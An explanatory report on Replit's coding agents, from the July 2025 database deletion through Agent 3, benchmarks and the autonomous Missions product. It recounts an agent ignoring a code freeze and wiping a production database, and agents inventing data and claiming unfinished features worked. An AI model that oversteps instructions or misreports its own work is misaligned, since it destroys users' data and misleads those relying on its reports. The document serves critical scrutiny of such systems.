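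In July 2025 the agent had no planning-only mode. Every conversation with it could lead to changes, so Lemkin could not safely discuss the project during a freeze. Replit released Plan mode on 5 September (Replit, 2025), five days before the funding announcement. Customers who selected it from a menu could ask questions and draw up task lists, and the agent did not change code or data until they pressed "Start building".

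Lemkin welcomed the idea of Plan mode but wrote that it "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". The mode did not lock the project, so the agent could make changes again as soon as someone returned to the normal mode.

Replit has since weakened this protection. By November 2026, Replit's *Plan vs build mode* told customers to ask for a plan in ordinary language, "without a separate mode", and to state explicitly if they did not want the agent to carry it out. The /plan shortcut is optional. A customer who wants the agent to leave the code alone therefore relies again on a written instruction, as Lemkin did. However, if the agent ignores that instruction, it can no longer directly change the production database that Replit manages.

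### The missing postmortem, and Lemkin's return

Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem that Masad promised. The closest substitute is its post *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which mentions Lemkin's case and lists the new safeguards in about 600 words. Masad also discussed the episode with Fast Company. A proper postmortem would have included the agent's command history, which could show when the records disappeared and whether `db:push` was responsible.

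Lemkin kept using Replit. On 22 July, four days after writing that he would never trust it again, he said he had restarted (Athrappully, 2025, *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*). SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* reports that he put three AI-assisted applications into use within 30 days, and SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* gives a later total of five. Both articles discuss vibe coding tools in general, so he may not have built all five applications on Replit. He advised readers to allow about a month for each application and spend 60% of that time on testing, partly because the agents still made up data and claimed that unfinished features worked.

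## How autonomous was the agent launched with the funding?

Replit released Agent 3, the third version of its coding agent, when it announced the funding on 10 September 2025. The agent could work on one request for up to 200 minutes, make the technical decisions itself and test the application it was building. The announcement included no figures for how often the finished applications worked. In internal tests that Replit's president described that autumn, almost every application had at least one broken feature before the agent began checking its work. AI models have improved a great deal since then. By late 2026, Replit had also allowed its agents to repair live applications and spend a customer's money.

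### How the agent works on a request

The agent runs a language model in a loop. The model receives the request and the state of the project, then outputs an action, such as writing a file, installing a package of ready-made code or creating a database table. Replit's software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action. If the application crashes, the model receives the error message and attempts a fix. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, reports in its case study *Transforming how users build software from scratch* that users of the first version saw a short notice for each action and could expand it to read the model's reasoning.

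In *The Three Pillars of Autonomy* (2025), a conference talk given about two months after the launch, Replit's president, Michele Catasta, explained how Agent 3 divides the work. A main agent writes the code and decides when it needs checking. It then starts a second agent, or subagent, which receives only the information it needs to test the application. The main agent gets back the subagent's last observation, and the system discards the rest. Replit had first used one agent for both jobs, but the mixture of code changes and browser actions confused it.

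The division also saves space, which matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Catasta said most tasks fit within 200,000 tokens, roughly 150,000 words, since the agent can keep plans and notes in files and read them later.

| Version | Release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | September 2024 | Built applications from a description, in runs of up to 2 minutes |
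| Agent 2 | February 2025 | Worked for up to 20 minutes |
| Agent 3 | September 2025 | Worked for up to 200 minutes, tested its own work and built other agents |
| Agent 4 | March 2026 | Ran several agents at once |
| Missions | November 2026 | Coordinated a swarm of agents working toward a goal within a budget |

### What Replit claimed for Agent 3

Replit called Agent 3 "ten times more autonomous than previous versions" without defining autonomy. The number probably comes from running times, since Agent 3 can run for 200 minutes and Agent 2's limit was 20.

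Catasta later argued against measuring autonomy this way. In the talk, he called an agent autonomous if it makes all the technical decisions, which it can do quickly when the request is narrow, and said that long runs happen only when the request is broad. He compared Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which needs a licensed driver ready to take over, with Waymo's taxis, whose passengers sit in the back. Replit wanted its agent to work like Waymo's taxis. In a launch-day post quoted in TestingCatalog's *ICYMI Replit launches Agent 3 for autonomous workflows and testing*, however, Masad had called Agent 3 the "Full Self-Driving" moment of software. By Catasta's comparison, that describes a product that still needs an expert ready to take over.

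Running time is also a poor guide to results. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) gives models a description of a web application and up to five hours to build it, then tests the application by clicking through it. On 3 December 2026, GLM 5.3 Flash averaged 84 minutes per application and passed 19% of the tests. Gemini 4 Hydrogen passed 76% in 14 minutes. Muse Ember passed 64% in under three minutes, not much longer than Replit's first agent could run. These are different models, so more time may still help any one of them.

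Nine days after the launch, Replit let users choose how independently the agent worked. Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025), a product update, lists four levels. At the lowest, the agent only carried out its task list. The second level added a review of the code, the third added a review of the whole application, and the highest let the agent plan entirely by itself. These levels governed how much planning and checking the agent did, not what it had permission to change.

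Agent 3 could also build other agents, including ones that ran on a schedule or answered messages in Slack and Telegram. Replit used Mastra's software for this, and Catasta told Mastra that Replit would "mask all the complexity from users" and show them a dashboard instead. Users therefore rely on Agent 3 both to build these agents correctly and to report accurately on what they are doing.

### How the agent tests its own work

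Catasta called features that look finished but do nothing "painted doors", such as a button with no code behind it or a page that shows invented data. Replit's internal evaluations found that more than 30% of features were broken when the agent first connected them. If faults were independent, an application with ten features would have about a 3% chance of having no faults, which fits Catasta's remark that almost every application had at least one.

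To find these faults, the subagent writes a short program that controls a web browser. For a to-do list, the program might add a task, check that it appears, then reload the page and check again. If the task has disappeared, the application displayed it without saving it. The main agent receives the result, changes the code and can request another test. The subagent also inspects the database, reads error logs and sends requests directly to the application's other components. Users can watch the browser as the program clicks buttons and fills in forms.

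Replit said its system was up to three times faster and ten times cheaper than "computer-use" models, which operate software by looking at screenshots and clicking. Some saving is plausible, because Replit's system uses screenshots only when other methods fail. The size of the saving is less certain, because Catasta put it at roughly ten times for both speed and cost, and neither account gives test conditions that would explain the difference.

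Independent research supports the general approach. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Vals AI's benchmark, found a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match) between how much models tested their work while building and how well they scored. Better models may simply test more, so the figure does not show how much testing itself helps.

Testing an application does not restrict the agent that builds it. A browser test would not have stopped the July 2025 database deletion, because the problem was a command the agent had permission to run. The agent also bases its tests on its own understanding of the request, so if it misunderstands the request, an application can pass without being what the user wanted.

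Security faults are another gap, since a form can work and still let strangers read what people typed into it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tests agents on features that human programmers built insecurely and later fixed. The agents' instructions don't mention the security problem, because people who vibe code are typically unaware of such risks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites a May 2026 Axios report on sensitive corporate and personal data exposed by AI coding tools.

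### How often the applications worked

Most available tests measure the underlying models and leave out Replit's own software. Tran and colleagues listed Replit Agent among several commercial products that could work for hours but had received little systematic evaluation.

The closest evidence is *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Replit and its investor Georgian. *ViBench* tested nine models on building or extending web applications, using tasks drawn from what people had made on Replit. An automatic tester then used each result as a customer would. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 46% of its results fully correct on the first try, followed by GPT-5.2 at 42%. Both models came out after Agent 3. Seven of the nine did worse when they extended their own code than when they extended a sound reference version, because earlier errors carried over. This matters for long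 runs, in which the agent mostly builds on its own code. Replit's testing loop may have raised its agent's success rate above that of the models alone, but the study did not measure this.

Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check*, on Georgian's site, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had an 87.8% pass rate on the benchmark's public leaderboard by May 2026. The improvement is probably large, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The later one covers 24 applications built from scratch and excludes extensions. No whole number out of 24 gives 87.8%, so the score may also count something smaller than whole applications or average many runs. Vaezipoor adds that Replit runs the benchmark about ten times a week to check the performance and cost of its own product.

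Vals AI's results, which do not come from Replit or its investors, show a similar rise. The best of the 16 models in the original paper scored 61.8%. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 83.5%, even though a test now counts as passed only if every step succeeds. Each application has 20 to 60 tests, so the best model still fails roughly three to ten per application, and a user would probably notice only some of those failures.

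User reports from the months after the launch provide limited evidence. In the top comment on *Replit Agent 3* at hunted.space, a site that collects comments on new products, a user asked how anyone could leave an agent alone for three hours without checking it and called for independent evaluation. According to AI Agent Store, a product directory, some tasks cost five times as much and took three times as long as with Agent 2. *Stop the Bleed* (2025), software vendor Weavy's guide to controlling Replit bills, describes a developer who spent $50 trying to fix one issue. These accounts show that expensive failures happened, but not how often.

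Masad has since confirmed that costs were hard to predict. In an August 2026 Platformer interview, *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, he compared entering a prompt in a vibe coding product to rolling dice. A prompt might cost $10 or $20, he said, or "it might take your entire credits for the month." He had trained a model to estimate the cost in advance and said it worked surprisingly well.

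### From one agent to a swarm

Catasta explained the reasoning behind Agent 4 in a talk. A user who waits hours for one agent may lose interest, and several agents working in parallel can finish sooner. But they use more computing power, because each may have to process much of the same background (80% in Catasta's illustration). Their changes can also conflict. A programmer could resolve these conflicts, but many of Replit's customers would not know what they were. Replit therefore planned for the main agent to divide the work so that the others rarely change the same things, and to combine the results itself.

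Two products from autumn 2026 extended the agents' authority beyond building. *Replit Monitoring Agent* (Cortright, 2026) describes an agent that responds when a published application fails. It finds the cause, writes and checks a fix, applies it to the live application and then reports the change. The owner may get a broken shop working again overnight, but learns about the change only after customers are using it. On 12 November, Replit (2026) announced that its agent could buy supplies and run Google advertisements for a business, and said the owner would keep "full control of the spend".

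Missions followed five days later. The user describes an outcome, and a group of agents plans, builds, tests and revises until they achieve it. Replit (2026) describes using Missions to build DataCat, a replacement for an outside application monitoring service, which records how software performs and raises an alert when something fails. In two days and within a $3,000 budget, the agents built dashboards, alerts and a way to trace requests through an application, then tested the system against performance and reliability targets.

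This is an impressive result for the money, but monitoring is a favorable case because speed and reliability are easy to measure and Replit has engineers who know what a good monitoring system should do. Replit's other example is "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers". There, the user sets the budget and boundaries and answers questions about what counts as success, such as whether a paid trial qualifies. The agents work out which industries to target, whom to approach and which problem to offer to solve.

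The budget limits what the user can lose directly, but not other kinds of harm. Agents could annoy a hundred potential customers for very little money. Preventing that depends on the boundaries, and on whether Replit's system enforces them or the agents only read them as instructions, as with the failed code freeze of July 2025.

### Customers who cannot check the work

The 2025 announcement already promised to automate "any type of work, not just software engineering". By autumn 2026, Replit's documentation included instructions for using the agent to produce weekly sales reports, find job candidates and phone potential customers to book product demonstrations. In *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, on Replit's blog, McLachlan (2026) proposed that designers and customer support staff change their company's main product themselves instead of waiting for an engineer. In *The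 Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, Masad (2026) described the larger aim as companies in which people set the direction and agents carry out the work.

Few people can program, so serving those who can't greatly enlarges Replit's market. It also removes a safeguard that most coding agents depend on, which is a programmer who can read a proposed change and reject it. An office worker mostly sees whether the application appears to work, and even that check is unreliable. Replit's first agent relied on users to test each feature, but Catasta said they did not want to spend time on this. When they did find a fault, they often could not describe it in a way that helped the agent.

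Technical knowledge seems to help even people who never look at the code. The main finding of *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) is in its title, and the researchers built a platform for the study that deliberately hid the source code. People who have studied computing may write more precise requests or know better what to test.

Masad argues that AI can solve the problems it creates. He told Platformer that agents were close to being better than people at writing secure software and finding security faults, and that they could maintain applications with light supervision. He said that Replit's own engineers now look at code only when it is about to go live, and that the company is increasingly automating that review too. Those engineers can still step in when an automated check misses something, but many of the customers Replit is now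 pursuing would have to hire someone to do that.
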